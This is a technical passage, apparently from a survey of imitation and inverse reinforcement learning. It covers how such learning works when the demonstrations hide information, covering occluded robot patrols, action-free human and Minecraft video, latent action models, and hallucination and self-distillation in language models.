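Modeling each patroller separately also causes errors. When two patrollers meet in the narrow corridor, one may stop to let the other pass, and a learner that models them separately has to attribute the stop to random error or a preference for stopping there. In simulation, such a learner predicted the patrollers' actions no better with the whole corridor in view than with a tenth of it, because a wider view included more of these encounters. Bogert and Doshi's full method models each encounter as a small game in which both robots choose how to get past, and its predictions improved as more of the corridor came into view.

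With real robots and about a tenth of the corridor in view, the hidden robot reached its goal in about 60 per cent of runs at best. In simulation, after watching for about six minutes, it did as well as a robot that already knew the patrollers' policies. The remaining failures were therefore mostly due to the difficulty of getting past two patrollers.

### Filling in the missing steps

Suppose a patroller disappears past the edge of the doorway and reappears there 12 steps later. The corridor continues for six more cells, so the patroller has probably walked to the end and back. A learner that connects the two sightings by the shortest route assumes that the patroller turned round almost at once. This leaves about ten steps that the learner can only explain as a preference for standing still. As a result, it expects the patroller to be just round the corner when the patroller is at the far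 end.

Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, treat the unseen steps as hidden variables and alternate between two calculations. The first takes the current estimate of the reward and works out how probable each way of completing the recording is. The second re-estimates the reward from the completed recordings, each weighted by its probability. If $Y$ is the visible part of one of $N$ recordings, $Z$ a possible hidden part and $\theta$ the current reward weights, the average count of feature $k$ becomes

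$$\hat\phi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{Y}\sum_{Z} P(Z \mid Y, \theta)\,\phi_k(Y,Z),$$

where $\phi_k(Y,Z)$ is how often the feature occurs in the two parts together. The learner repeats both calculations until the weights stop changing.

If the patroller keeps moving in 95 per cent of the steps that the learner sees, the probability of 12 moves in a row is 0.54, while the probability of ten stops in a row is about one in ten trillion. The learner therefore infers that the patroller walked to the end while out of sight. This assumes that the patroller wants the same things out of sight as in view. If the patroller had instead stopped at a charging station behind the wall, the learner would wrongly infer that it had kept walking.

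The main experiment hid part of each action rather than part of the route. A person sorted 24 balls into two bins by colour while cameras recorded the movements. Half of the balls were soft clay, which the person had to grip gently. The cameras couldn't measure grip force, so the only clue to it was that gentle handling takes longer on average.

An example with invented numbers shows how the alternation uses this clue. Suppose that 80 per cent of gentle grips are slow and only 20 per cent of firm ones. The person always grips clay gently, so 80 per cent of the recorded grips on clay are slow. The learner starts by assuming that half of the grips on clay are gentle. Under that assumption, a slow grip is gentle with probability 0.8 and a fast one with probability 0.2, which makes the expected share of gentle grips

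$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

The learner adjusts the reward to make 68 per cent of grips gentle and repeats the calculation, which gives 79 per cent. The next round gives 84 per cent, and the figure eventually approaches 100. For the hard balls, it approaches zero.

If both grips took equally long, the first calculation would return whatever share the learner started with, and repeating it would not change that share. As with the tail light, the method can only recover a hidden fact that affects what the learner observes. Even then, it may settle on a poor answer, so Bogert and colleagues run it from several starting points.

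A robot arm then sorted 24 balls using each learned reward.

| What the learner did about the hidden grip | Sorted | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Used Bogert and Doshi's 2014 approach | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| Filled it in | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Had the grip in the recording | 23 | 1 | 0 |

The learner that ignored the grip still sorted by colour, but it did not learn to be gentle and squashed 11 of the 12 clay balls. The 2014 approach inferred that the person wanted to be gentle with the hard balls and with only one of the two colours of clay. Filling in the grip worked as well as recording it, although each learner had only one demonstration and the table shows only one test per learner.

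Later work relaxes other assumptions. In the original patrol, the hidden robot was told that the patrollers' actions failed a third of the time. Without this information, it might mistake a failed move for a deliberate stop. *Toward Estimating Others' Transition Models Under Occlusion for Multi-Robot IRL* (Bogert and Doshi, 2015) has the learner estimate the failure rates as well. *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion* (Bogert and Doshi, 2017) extends the filling-in method to several robots, which may block each other from view. *I2RL* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2020) updates the estimate of intent as new demonstrations arrive, and proves that the estimate improves as they accumulate.

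### Listening to the patrol

Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, gave the hidden robot a microphone so that it could hear the patroller when the corridor was out of view. Sound intensity falls with the square of the distance, so the sound of a patroller that walks from 5 metres away to 15 becomes a ninth as intense, while the sound of one that waits round the corner stays constant. This difference helps the learner, which then no longer has to assume that the patroller behaves the same way out of sight as in view, to tell the detour from the delay.

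The robot uses its range finder when the patroller is in view and the microphone otherwise. It then scores every possible route by how well it fits both the readings and the current estimate of what the patroller wants:

$$P(\text{route} \mid \text{readings}) \propto P(s_0)\prod_t P(o_t \mid s_t,a_t)\;\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\;P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is the reading at time $t$, and $\pi$ is the patroller's policy under the current reward. With five possible actions per step, 12 unseen steps allow 244 million sequences, so the program samples likely routes instead of listing them all.

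A simpler method picks the most likely position and action separately for each moment. In a noisy corridor, its estimates can show the patroller jumping from one end to the other. With real robots, the full method succeeded in 7 of 10 runs and the simpler one in 4, while setting off at a random time succeeded in 1. The difference between 7 and 4 could be due to chance, but in simulation the full method's advantage grew as the researchers added noise.

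### Cameras that make mistakes

Errors in the recording can make a careful person look careless. Suppose a worker puts every blemished onion in a bin and every good one back on the conveyor belt. Half of the onions are blemished, and the learner's software mislabels three in ten. The recording then shows 30 per cent of the onions labelled "good" going into the bin. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the learner would infer a mild preference of 0.85 units for keeping good onions, even though the worker never throws one away.

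Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, studied recordings of onion sorting that had both errors and gaps. They estimated that their software misread the scene about 30 per cent of the time, and passers-by blocked the camera for an average of four steps per demonstration. Their method uses the known error rates to judge how likely each recorded label is. It also replaces the alternation with a single calculation that adds up the probabilities of all plausible completions and adjusts the reward to increase the total. On this task, it ran more than ten times faster than the filling-in method.

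A robot arm sorted 50 imitation onions with each policy learned from 12 demonstrations. With the new method, 92 per cent of the onions it put in the bin were blemished, and it removed 77 per cent of all the blemished onions. With the older method, which the researchers had also given the error rates, the figures were 62 and 64 per cent. The robot threw away 2 good onions with the new method and 10 with the older one.

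Both methods assume that the worker sees every onion correctly and that only the learner's view is faulty. If the worker misses a blemish on the underside of an onion and puts it back on the belt, the learner counts this as evidence that she doesn't mind blemished onions there.

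## Learning from videos that do not record the actions

The recording in the ball-sorting experiment lacked one detail of each action, the grip, but most video of people at work doesn't record the actions at all. The internet has plenty of such video, and OpenAI's examples include people making presentations, digital artists drawing sunsets and Minecraft players building houses. A viewer can see the effect of each key press or pen stroke, but the file doesn't record the key press or stroke itself. Behaviour cloning can't use these videos directly because it needs an action paired with each observation.

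People make these videos for their own reasons, so they cost researchers little, whereas robot demonstrations require a robot, a prepared scene and usually an operator. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what robots can learn from video recorded by cameras that people wear while they work. One dataset it lists, Ego4D, has 3,700 hours of daily activities. Even a complete record of a person's movements would have to be converted into motor commands for the robot, because human hands don't use motor commands.

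### Working out the action from the frames

An inverse dynamics model predicts the action that led from one observation to the next, $p(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t+1})$. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018), the learner first tries out actions itself and trains such a model on the results. The model then labels the demonstrator's frames with actions, and the learner trains a policy on them by ordinary behavioral cloning. If a figure in a maze moves one square to the right, the label is "right". If the figure is already against the right-hand wall and stays there, the player may have pressed "right" or nothing, because the frames would be the same in either case.

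OpenAI applied the idea on a much larger scale. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid people to play Minecraft while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements, then trained an inverse model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. On recordings not used in training, the model predicted 90.6 per cent of key presses correctly and explained 97 per cent of the variation in mouse movements.

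The team searched the web and found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video. They removed segments that came from other game modes or had overlays such as the player's face, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse model labelled all of it, and a network with half a billion parameters learned to predict the labels from the frames so far.

This works because labelling the actions in a video is easier than imitating the player. Suppose a player comes to a fork in a cave. A clone has to predict which way she will turn, which depends on plans that the frames don't show. The inverse model also receives the later frames, in which the view has already swung to the left. In the team's comparison, the inverse model needed about a hundredth as much data as a clone. A later test suggested that 100 hours of labelled play would have been nearly as good as 1,962 hours.

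The clone learned to chop down trees, cut planks and occasionally build a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 50 seconds. It built 0.19 tables per hour of play, while the paid players built 5.44. It also couldn't follow instructions, because it had only learned what players tend to do next.

The team then trained it further on videos of the early game, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Reinforcement learning without the videos earned almost no reward. The table shows how often the finished agent and human players with the same goal obtained each item within ten minutes.

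| Item | Agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues were the first to report an agent that made diamond tools in Minecraft. But the game suits the method unusually well because it has three advantages that a video of someone cooking lacks: the player acts on the same screen that the video shows, the agent uses the same mouse and keyboard as the player, and most key presses visibly change the picture.

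### Matching what happens instead

A learner can also ignore the actions and try to make the same things happen. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) uses a discriminator, as in third-person imitation, but gives it pairs of successive states $(s, s')$. Let $\mu_E(s,s')$ and $\mu_L(s,s')$ be the share of all steps that go from $s$ to $s'$ for the demonstrator and the learner. One suitable reward is

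$$r(s,s') = \log\frac{\mu_E(s,s')}{\mu_L(s,s')}.$$

If a certain step makes up 8 per cent of the demonstrator's steps and 2 per cent of the learner's, the reward for taking it is $\log 4 = 1.39$. The reward falls to zero once the learner takes that step as often as the demonstrator does.

A learner can match the demonstrator's steps only if it can take them. A robot that moves half as fast as the demonstrator can't, and *Learning from Observation* describes methods for such cases that match only how often each state occurs. This loses the order of events. Videos of someone opening a drawer and of someone closing it can contain the same drawer positions, so a learner that counts only positions can't tell which the person wanted.

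Either way, the learner has to practise, and it gets no reward for imitating events it never brings about. In Minecraft, getting one log takes 60 consecutive hits on a tree. An agent that chose at random whether to hit at each step would succeed about once in $10^{18}$ attempts. Cloning from labelled video avoids this problem because it needs no practice.

### Inventing codes for the actions

The third method invents its own labels. An early version, *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018), learned a policy over made-up "latent" actions from the videos alone, and then matched these to real actions with a little practice. Many later systems follow LAPO, which Schmidt and Jiang published in 2023. It trains two networks together:

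$$z = f(o, o'), \qquad \hat{o}' = g(o, z), \qquad \text{minimising } \|\hat{o}' - o'\|^2.$$

The first network takes two successive frames, $o$ and $o'$, and encodes the change between them as a short code $z$. The second predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. Because the code is too short to hold a whole picture, it should hold only what the second network can't predict from the earlier frame, such as whether the player went left or right. A policy then learns to predict the code from the current frame, and a small labelled dataset shows which real action each code stands for.

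Nothing in this objective mentions the person, though. The code describes whatever changed.

### When the background looks like an action

Suppose a fixed camera films a cook beside an open window. Between one frame and the next, she slides a pan one unit left or right, and the wind moves a curtain two units left or right. Each direction is equally likely, and the code can hold only one number. The prediction has a squared error of 4 if the code records the pan's movement and only 1 if it records the curtain's, so training leads the code to record the curtain's. A policy built on these codes learns to predict the wind, and a learner that treats the codes as the cook's choices concludes that she was trying to move the curtain. A longer code would hold both movements but would not show which one was hers.

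Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, prove that this happens generally in a simplified model. They replace both networks with linear functions and assume that each frame is the previous one plus two changes,

$$o' = o + q + \varepsilon,$$

where the person causes $q$ and everything else causes $\varepsilon$. If neither change depends on the current frame, training the model is equivalent to principal component analysis of $q + \varepsilon$. This standard technique finds the directions in which data vary most. The code therefore keeps the largest movements, whoever caused them.

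In the simulations, the code captured the person's actions first when the background movements were half as large as the person's. When the background movements were twice as large, the code captured them first, and it included them at every code length. Fine noise spread evenly over the picture, like camera sensor grain, did little harm even at half the strength of the actions.

A consistent demonstrator causes a different problem. If the cook always slides the pan left when it is on the right-hand burner, the second network can predict the slide from the earlier frame, so the code doesn't need to include it. The code keeps only the behaviour that the frame doesn't predict. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues therefore recommend including more varied, exploratory behaviour, although demonstrations usually come from experts who know exactly what to do.

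They also suggest removing shaky clips and using a few real action labels while the code is being learned. In the simulation with a strong background, labels for 1 per cent of the data were enough for the code to pick out the actions. Their proof that labels help covers only the extreme case where the labels outweigh everything else and the background never moves in the same way as the things the person controls.

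Real systems aren't linear, but an experiment with neural networks gave much the same result. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues added moving background videos, camera shake and changes in the agent's colour to four simulated walking and running tasks. LAPO then did worse than cloning only the few labelled recordings. Several changes to its design made the codes eight times better at predicting the true actions, but the resulting policies were only slightly better than cloning.

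Using the labels earlier, while the codes were forming, helped much more. With labels for 2.5 per cent of the data, policies performed 4.2 times better on average and reached 44 per cent of the score of a clone trained with every label. Even these results may be optimistic, because the researchers tuned the methods using the true actions, which a project with real unlabelled video wouldn't have.

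### When the codes match the real actions

Two theoretical papers study when unlabelled video is enough to determine the actions. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) starts from an example in which the meaning of a code depends on location. Code 1 stands for "left" and code 2 for "right" in one place, and the meanings are swapped in another. The codes still predict every frame perfectly, but a translation from codes to actions learned from a small labelled dataset in one place would be wrong in the other.

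Lachapelle proves that a version of LAPO avoids this, given unlimited data and a finite set of actions. Each real action gets a code of its own that means the same thing everywhere. The proof needs four conditions:

- The effect of an action changes smoothly from one situation to a similar one.
- Different actions always have different effects.
- The situations in which the person takes a given action form one connected region.
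- For any two actions, these regions overlap or at least touch.

The third condition prevents the swap. If the cook pushes things left at the stove and at the sink, but never in between, a code's meaning at the stove need not match its meaning at the sink. The fourth rules out a cook who only pushes left at the stove and only pushes right at the sink. Her location would predict the push, so one code could stand for both pushes.

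The theorem also assumes that the current frame and the action fully determine the next frame. The curtain example violates this assumption unless the wind can be predicted from the current frame.

*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) allows for chance events. Schur's example is a video of a television that changes channel 30 per cent of the time. Someone off camera may be pressing a working remote 30 per cent of the time, or the television may be faulty and changing channel by itself. Schur proves that recordings of one person generally aren't enough to tell such explanations apart.

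Several people can, if the recordings identify them. When person $e$ is acting, the probability of the next frame is

$$p(o' \mid o, e) = \sum_a p(o' \mid o, a)\, \pi_e(a \mid o).$$

The effects of actions, $p(o' \mid o, a)$, are the same for everyone, and only the habits $\pi_e$ differ. If a television's channel changes equally often for all viewers, it is probably changing automatically. If it changes more often for some viewers than for others, some viewers must be changing it.

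Suppose the channel changes 10 per cent of the time when nobody presses the button and 90 per cent when someone does. One viewer never presses it and another always does, so the recordings show rates of 10 and 90 per cent. Among the explanations that fit, Schur's method picks the one in which the actions differ least in their effects. Here that explanation is correct. But if the two viewers press the button 25 and 75 per cent of the time, the recordings show rates of 30 and 70 per cent, and the method wrongly assigns these rates to the two actions.

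The theorem therefore requires the demonstrators' habits to differ enough. With two actions, one demonstrator must always take the first and another must always take the second. With more actions, the condition is less strict, but there must be at least as many demonstrators as actions, and the learner must know how many actions there are. Each action must also have a distinguishable effect. The method then recovers the actions' effects and each demonstrator's habits, but it needs a few labels to name the actions.

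The hardest condition for internet video to meet may be that a person's identity affects the next frame only through the person's actions. The condition holds when several cooks use the same kitchen, because the curtain moves equally often for all of them. If each cook films at home and one has a draughtier window, the learner attributes the difference in curtain movement to the cooks.

### Human video in 2025 and 2026

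Since the Minecraft project, the amount of human video used to train robots has grown quickly. *EgoScale* (2026) used more than 20,000 hours of first-person video to train a policy for robot hands. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting human movements by about the same amount, and this error was strongly correlated with how well real robots performed. The policy still needed a smaller set of matched human and robot data to transfer what it had learned from human hands to robot hands.

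*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that human data helped a robot policy more when the policy's earlier training had been more diverse. In a task with eggs, diverse earlier training was not enough without human demonstrations. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes a trend towards learning skilled manipulation mainly from human video, with a small amount of robot data added.

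Software can now estimate the position of a hand from ordinary video, and a robot can convert the hand's path into its own movements, so many of these systems don't need to invent codes. This is a form of the first method, with hand positions in place of key presses. The approach fails when the hand leaves the picture or an object hides it, and Wang and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated path can become errors in the robot's training labels.

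Latent actions are still used, often with extra guidance about what to encode. *GeoLAM* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained latent action codes on 19,860 hours of human video without action labels. During training, a second network tracked points in three dimensions, and the codes had to predict how those points and surfaces moved. The system subtracted the typical movement across the picture, which mostly comes from the camera, and gave little weight to things that stood still.

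This guidance reduced the average error in predicting robot movements from 0.46 to 0.29. The team then trained a policy on 100 demonstrations of a real robot arm placing a bowl on a plate. In unfamiliar scenes, the policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 13 for a similar policy without the codes. This difference could be due to chance.

Tracking movement in three dimensions should help with a shaking camera or a change in the light, but it would not obviously help with the curtain, which really moves. Discounting the camera's movement may also remove useful information, because a person wearing a camera moves it by turning to look at things. In the experiments with robot operators, those head movements were part of the skill.

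### What else the video leaves out

Even when every action is labelled correctly, a video shows little of the force a person uses. Someone scrubbing a stain and someone dusting a lacquered table may move their hands along the same path. A learner that infers goals from the path has no evidence that the first person wanted to apply pressure and the second wanted to avoid scratches. Wang and colleagues say that ordinary video may not determine friction or hidden points of contact either. They suggest supplementing it with a small amount of data from touch or force sensors.

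Some systems use video to judge a robot's progress instead of its movements, for instance by scoring how closely the scene resembles the end of a successful demonstration. A hand around a cup looks much the same whether or not its grip is firm, so the robot may get a high score without completing the task. Measuring progress by elapsed time is also unreliable. If a person takes ten seconds to pick up a spoon and pauses for four of them, the model counts the pause as 40 per cent of the work. Removing a part that was put in backwards is also progress, even though it looks like undoing work.

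If videos leave out failures, a learner can also misjudge the demonstrator's preferences. Suppose that tossing a pancake works 60 per cent of the time, but people upload only the successful tosses. A perfect toss is worth 10 units, a ruined pancake 0, and a pancake turned safely with a spatula 8. A cook who knows the odds values a toss at 6, so under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ she uses the spatula 88 per cent of the time. A learner that has seen only successful tosses values a toss at 10 and expects her to use the spatula 12 per cent of the time. To explain her choices, the learner has to conclude that she dislikes the act of tossing by 4 units, when she actually avoids it because she might ruin the pancake.

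Recordings of failures would correct the learner's estimate of the odds, and some projects now include them. The reward model Robometer is trained on failed and clumsy attempts as well as good ones. The dataset CaptainCook4D contains videos of people making mistakes as they follow recipes. It has 94.5 hours of video, about a fortieth as much as Ego4D.

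## Language models taught by someone who knows the answer

Developers fine-tune language models on answers written by people who know things the model doesn't, or can look them up. The answers rarely show how the writer knew them, so a model that imitates them may learn to answer confidently whether or not it knows the answer. In 2026, researchers also studied a version of this knowledge gap in which the teacher is a copy of the model that has read the solution.

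### Confident answers to unfamiliar questions

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as if they were facts, which researchers call hallucination. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk at Berkeley that imitation is part of the cause. Leo Gao had made a similar argument in a 2021 post, "Behavior cloning is miscalibrated".

Suppose a writer looks up the year a minor composer died and states it, but the model can only narrow it down to 20 equally likely years. As with the four doors, cloning teaches the model to average over what an informed writer would do, so it names each year 5 per cent of the time. It never writes "I don't know", because the writer never did. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, the model averages −0.9, so it would score higher by admitting ignorance.

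A writer might answer a question with a year because she has checked it. The training data contain only the question and her answer, so the model wrongly learns that such questions call for a definite year. Conversely, if she answers "I'm not sure" when the model could have given the correct date, the model learns to withhold it.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied how many of the facts in the fine-tuning data were new to the model. The model learned new facts more slowly than familiar ones, and the more new facts it learned, the more mistakes it made on facts it had gotten right before fine-tuning. This fits the argument, though another explanation might be that new facts simply interfere with old ones.

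One remedy is to remove answers the model doesn't know from the training data, or replace them with "I don't know". Someone has to test the model first, because the right label depends on what the model knows. Another remedy is to reward or penalise the model's own answers. Under the scoring above, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 50 per cent sure. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, the threshold rises to 75 per cent.

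### Believing one's own guess

A guess also affects what the model writes next. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why using an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model learns from recordings that omit what the expert was told. In these recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

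The model then has to choose for itself. It picks a box at random and, before looking inside, becomes certain that the prize is there, because in the recordings an open box always meant a prize. In the notation used for the motorway,

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The first formula is correct for someone watching the expert, while the second is correct for the model's own choice $a$, which it made without knowing where the prize was. Ortega and his co-authors call confusing the two a delusion. The latching student in the button task made this mistake repeatedly.

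The composer's date works the same way. Suppose writers get the year right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over the other 19 possible years. A reader who sees "1874" should then be 95 per cent sure of it. A model that has just guessed 1874 should still give that year a probability of 5 per cent, but if it treats its own guess as if a writer had written it, it will give 95 per cent too. It may then calculate the composer's age at death from that guess.

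The remedy is for the model to update on the results of its actions, but not on the actions themselves. This requires knowing which words came from the model and what the expert's choices depended on. Ortega and colleagues show that ordinary training can teach a model to do this if the error signal for its own actions is counterfactual, meaning that it reflects what the expert would have done in the model's place. The teacher's labels in DAgger provide this signal. The delusion also does less harm when the model's observations already reveal what the expert knew.

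### A copy that has read the solution

On-policy self-distillation applies the same arrangement to language models, with the model as its own teacher. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the problem of finding the derivative of $3x^2 + 2x - 5$ at $x = 2$.

1. The student receives the problem and writes an attempt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
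2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the problem, the solution ($6x + 2$, which gives 14) and a request to solve the problem its own way.
3. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's attempt and, at every position, gives a probability for each possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the process repeats with new problems.

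Let $x$ be the problem, $y^*$ the solution and $\hat y$ the student's attempt, with $\hat y_{<n}$ the part before position $n$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat y_{<n}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<n})\big)\right],$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. At the start they differ only because of $y^*$, as long as both copies run in the same mode. Zhao and colleagues also cap how much any one token can add to the sum, because words of style otherwise outweighed the mathematics.

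Self-distillation is attractive because it takes little computation. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually scores only the final answer, while the teacher here provides feedback on every token. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B for 50 steps with each method. Self-distillation took 0.66 processor-hours and raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 34.0 to 38.0 per cent. Reinforcement learning took 114 processor-hours and raised it to 37.1 per cent. With the larger Qwen3-4B, however, self-distillation lowered accuracy from 62.3 to 60.1 per cent, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

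Small differences on such tests mean little. Robert and Qader (2026) note in their review *One Symptom, Three Levers* that the American competition AIME has only 30 questions, so one question is worth more than three percentage points. Zhao and colleagues reported a rise from 36.7 to 43.9 per cent on the 2025 AIME, but 43.9 was the best result during training, and the final figure was 41.1.

### Where it helps and where it hurts

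The clearest losses are in thinking models, which reason at length before they answer. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five of them this way, and each model's average accuracy over three mathematics competitions fell by between 0.8 and 6.4 percentage points. The largest drop was from 37.2 to 30.8 per cent, a relative loss of 17 per cent.

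They then varied the teacher of the model with the largest loss, Qwen3-1.7B:

| Teacher | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% |
| A larger model without the solution | 39.2% |
| The same larger model with the solution | 35.0% |
| A copy of the student with the solution | 30.8% |

Giving the larger teacher the solution turned a gain into a loss. All the trained students practised on attempts of at most 4,096 tokens, so the limit on attempt length alone can't explain the losses.

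The losses appeared mainly when the students could write long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the students did as well after training as before, or better, but by 32,000 tokens they did the same or worse. Models that don't reason at length mostly improved slightly. In two tests on arithmetic puzzles, for example, their accuracy rose from 55.3 to 55.9 per cent and from 48.8 to 49.4 per cent.

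The range of problems matters too. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, examined SDPO, a closely related method that had worked well on 2,400 chemistry questions of only six types. Training with it on a broad set of 14,000 mathematics problems cut one thinking model's accuracy on an unseen competition by about 40 per cent in relative terms. Another model, trained on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, quickly mastered those problems with answers up to eight times shorter, but did worse on others.

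### How much the solution contributes

Some of the gains have little to do with showing the teacher the solution. Qwen3 models can have thinking turned on or off, and several studies pair a thinking teacher with a student that answers directly. The student can learn from such a teacher even if the teacher has seen only the problem. When the teacher and student are copies of the same model, run in the same mode on the same text, their probabilities are identical and the student learns nothing.

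*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) compared thinking teachers that had the solution with thinking teachers that didn't. After 20 training steps, students whose teachers had the solution were ahead by one or two percentage points when answering directly. After 100 steps, students whose teachers didn't have it were ahead by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points for models of three sizes, although the 1.4-point difference could be chance. The students may have been learning to do directly what the same model could already do in thinking mode.

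*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) found that showing the teacher the solution helped modestly. In Qwen3-1.7B, distillation raised accuracy by 1.8 points without the solution and by 3.1 points with a polished one. The difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing six kinds of help. Switching the student to long attempts in thinking mode turned the gains into losses, even though the solutions and teacher stayed the same.

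The content of the help can have surprising effects. Li and colleagues changed what the teacher read while keeping teacher and student in the same mode. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across five models for two limits on the length of the student's practice attempts.

| What the teacher read | Up to 256 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
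| The solution to a different problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| The correct final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

An irrelevant solution did less harm than the right answer. In Qwen3-1.7B it even raised accuracy, from 34.0 to 36.8 per cent, compared with 35.1 for the answer alone. In another test on the same model, students scored 40.8 and 42.2 per cent when their teachers had wrong answers and 39.9 when their teachers had correct ones, so the students can't have been learning the answers.

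The likely reason is that the teacher's probabilities depend on everything in the text it is given beforehand, including style and length. A worked solution to any problem may improve the teacher's mathematics more than a bare number does. But relevance can still matter. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a solution with an equally long one to another problem, accuracy fell by about two points in each of two comparisons.

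### A teacher that stops hesitating

A common explanation for the losses is that someone who knows the answer has no need to doubt. Kim and colleagues measured this on 100 mathematics problems. Without help, a thinking model used an average of 182.5 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" per answer, and was right 30 per cent of the time. After it read a full solution with all the reasoning, it used 8.8 such words and was right 98 per cent of the time. When it read only the short final write-up, without the reasoning, it still used 159.8 such words.

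A student can't safely copy this confidence. Suppose it gets 30 per cent of steps of a certain kind wrong and can't tell which, but rereading is quick and would catch every mistake. It should then reread every such step. A teacher that recognised every mistake would write "wait" only after the wrong steps. The student would copy only the average rate, so it would reread a random 30 per cent of these steps and catch 30 per cent of its mistakes. If the teacher recognised only one mistake in five, the student would reread 6 per cent of the steps and catch 6 per cent of its mistakes. It would have inferred that such steps rarely need checking, but the teacher skipped the checks because it had read the solution.

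Real teachers seem closer to the second case. In Qiu and Agarwal's tests, the solution raised the largest model's success at recovering from a student's error from 63 to 88.5 per cent. But when the researchers asked teachers with the solution whether a flawed attempt was correct so far, they flagged only 13 to 25.5 per cent of the flawed ones. A teacher can apparently get back to the right answer by following the solution, without noticing where the student went wrong. (These were direct questions, so the teacher's token probabilities might still carry some information about errors.)

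Kaur and colleagues looked at those probabilities. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the student wrote "but" where it reconsidered, and the informed teacher gave that word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did. The teacher also discouraged "But wait" in an attempt that ended in a wrong answer, where doubt would have been useful.

Several experiments show that losing expressions of doubt can do harm. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent when it had written the answers unaided, and to 20.2 per cent when it had written them with the solution in front of it. The answers written with the solution were also about six times shorter, so hesitation wasn't the only difference. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*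 (2026), much the same team fine-tuned models on their own reasoning with the expressions of doubt suppressed. The same model's accuracy fell from 50 to 30 per cent, or from 15 correct answers to 9.

In a more direct test, Kim and colleagues penalised ten hesitation words during reinforcement learning. Answers became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than with SDPO. This shows that discouraging doubt can reduce accuracy, but not how much of the accuracy loss from self-distillation it causes.

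Other results don't fit this explanation so well. Zhang and colleagues found that informed teachers discouraged words of reconsideration both where students improved and where they got worse. When the researchers stopped penalising those words, students used them about as often as before and became no more accurate. However, they ran this test only where training was already helping, so it can't rule out the explanation for thinking models. Li and colleagues found that thinking students became less accurate while their answers grew 18 per cent longer, whereas Kaur and colleagues found that their students' answers grew shorter. Kaur's students also used backtracking words only slightly less often, 6.29 times per 1,000 tokens instead of 6.45. Kaur and her co-authors say they have not established the cause.

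### Changing what the teacher passes on

Some remedies filter the teacher's signal. Purified self-distillation, which Shen and colleagues published in 2026, discounts the part that comes from the solution alone and keeps the target close to what the model would do with only the problem. Qiu and Agarwal tested it with both copies in thinking mode. After 100 steps, it had raised students' accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points, while the standard method had lowered it by 1.9 to 3.6 points. A teacher without the solution would have had no effect in this setting, so the gain is good evidence that a solution can help.

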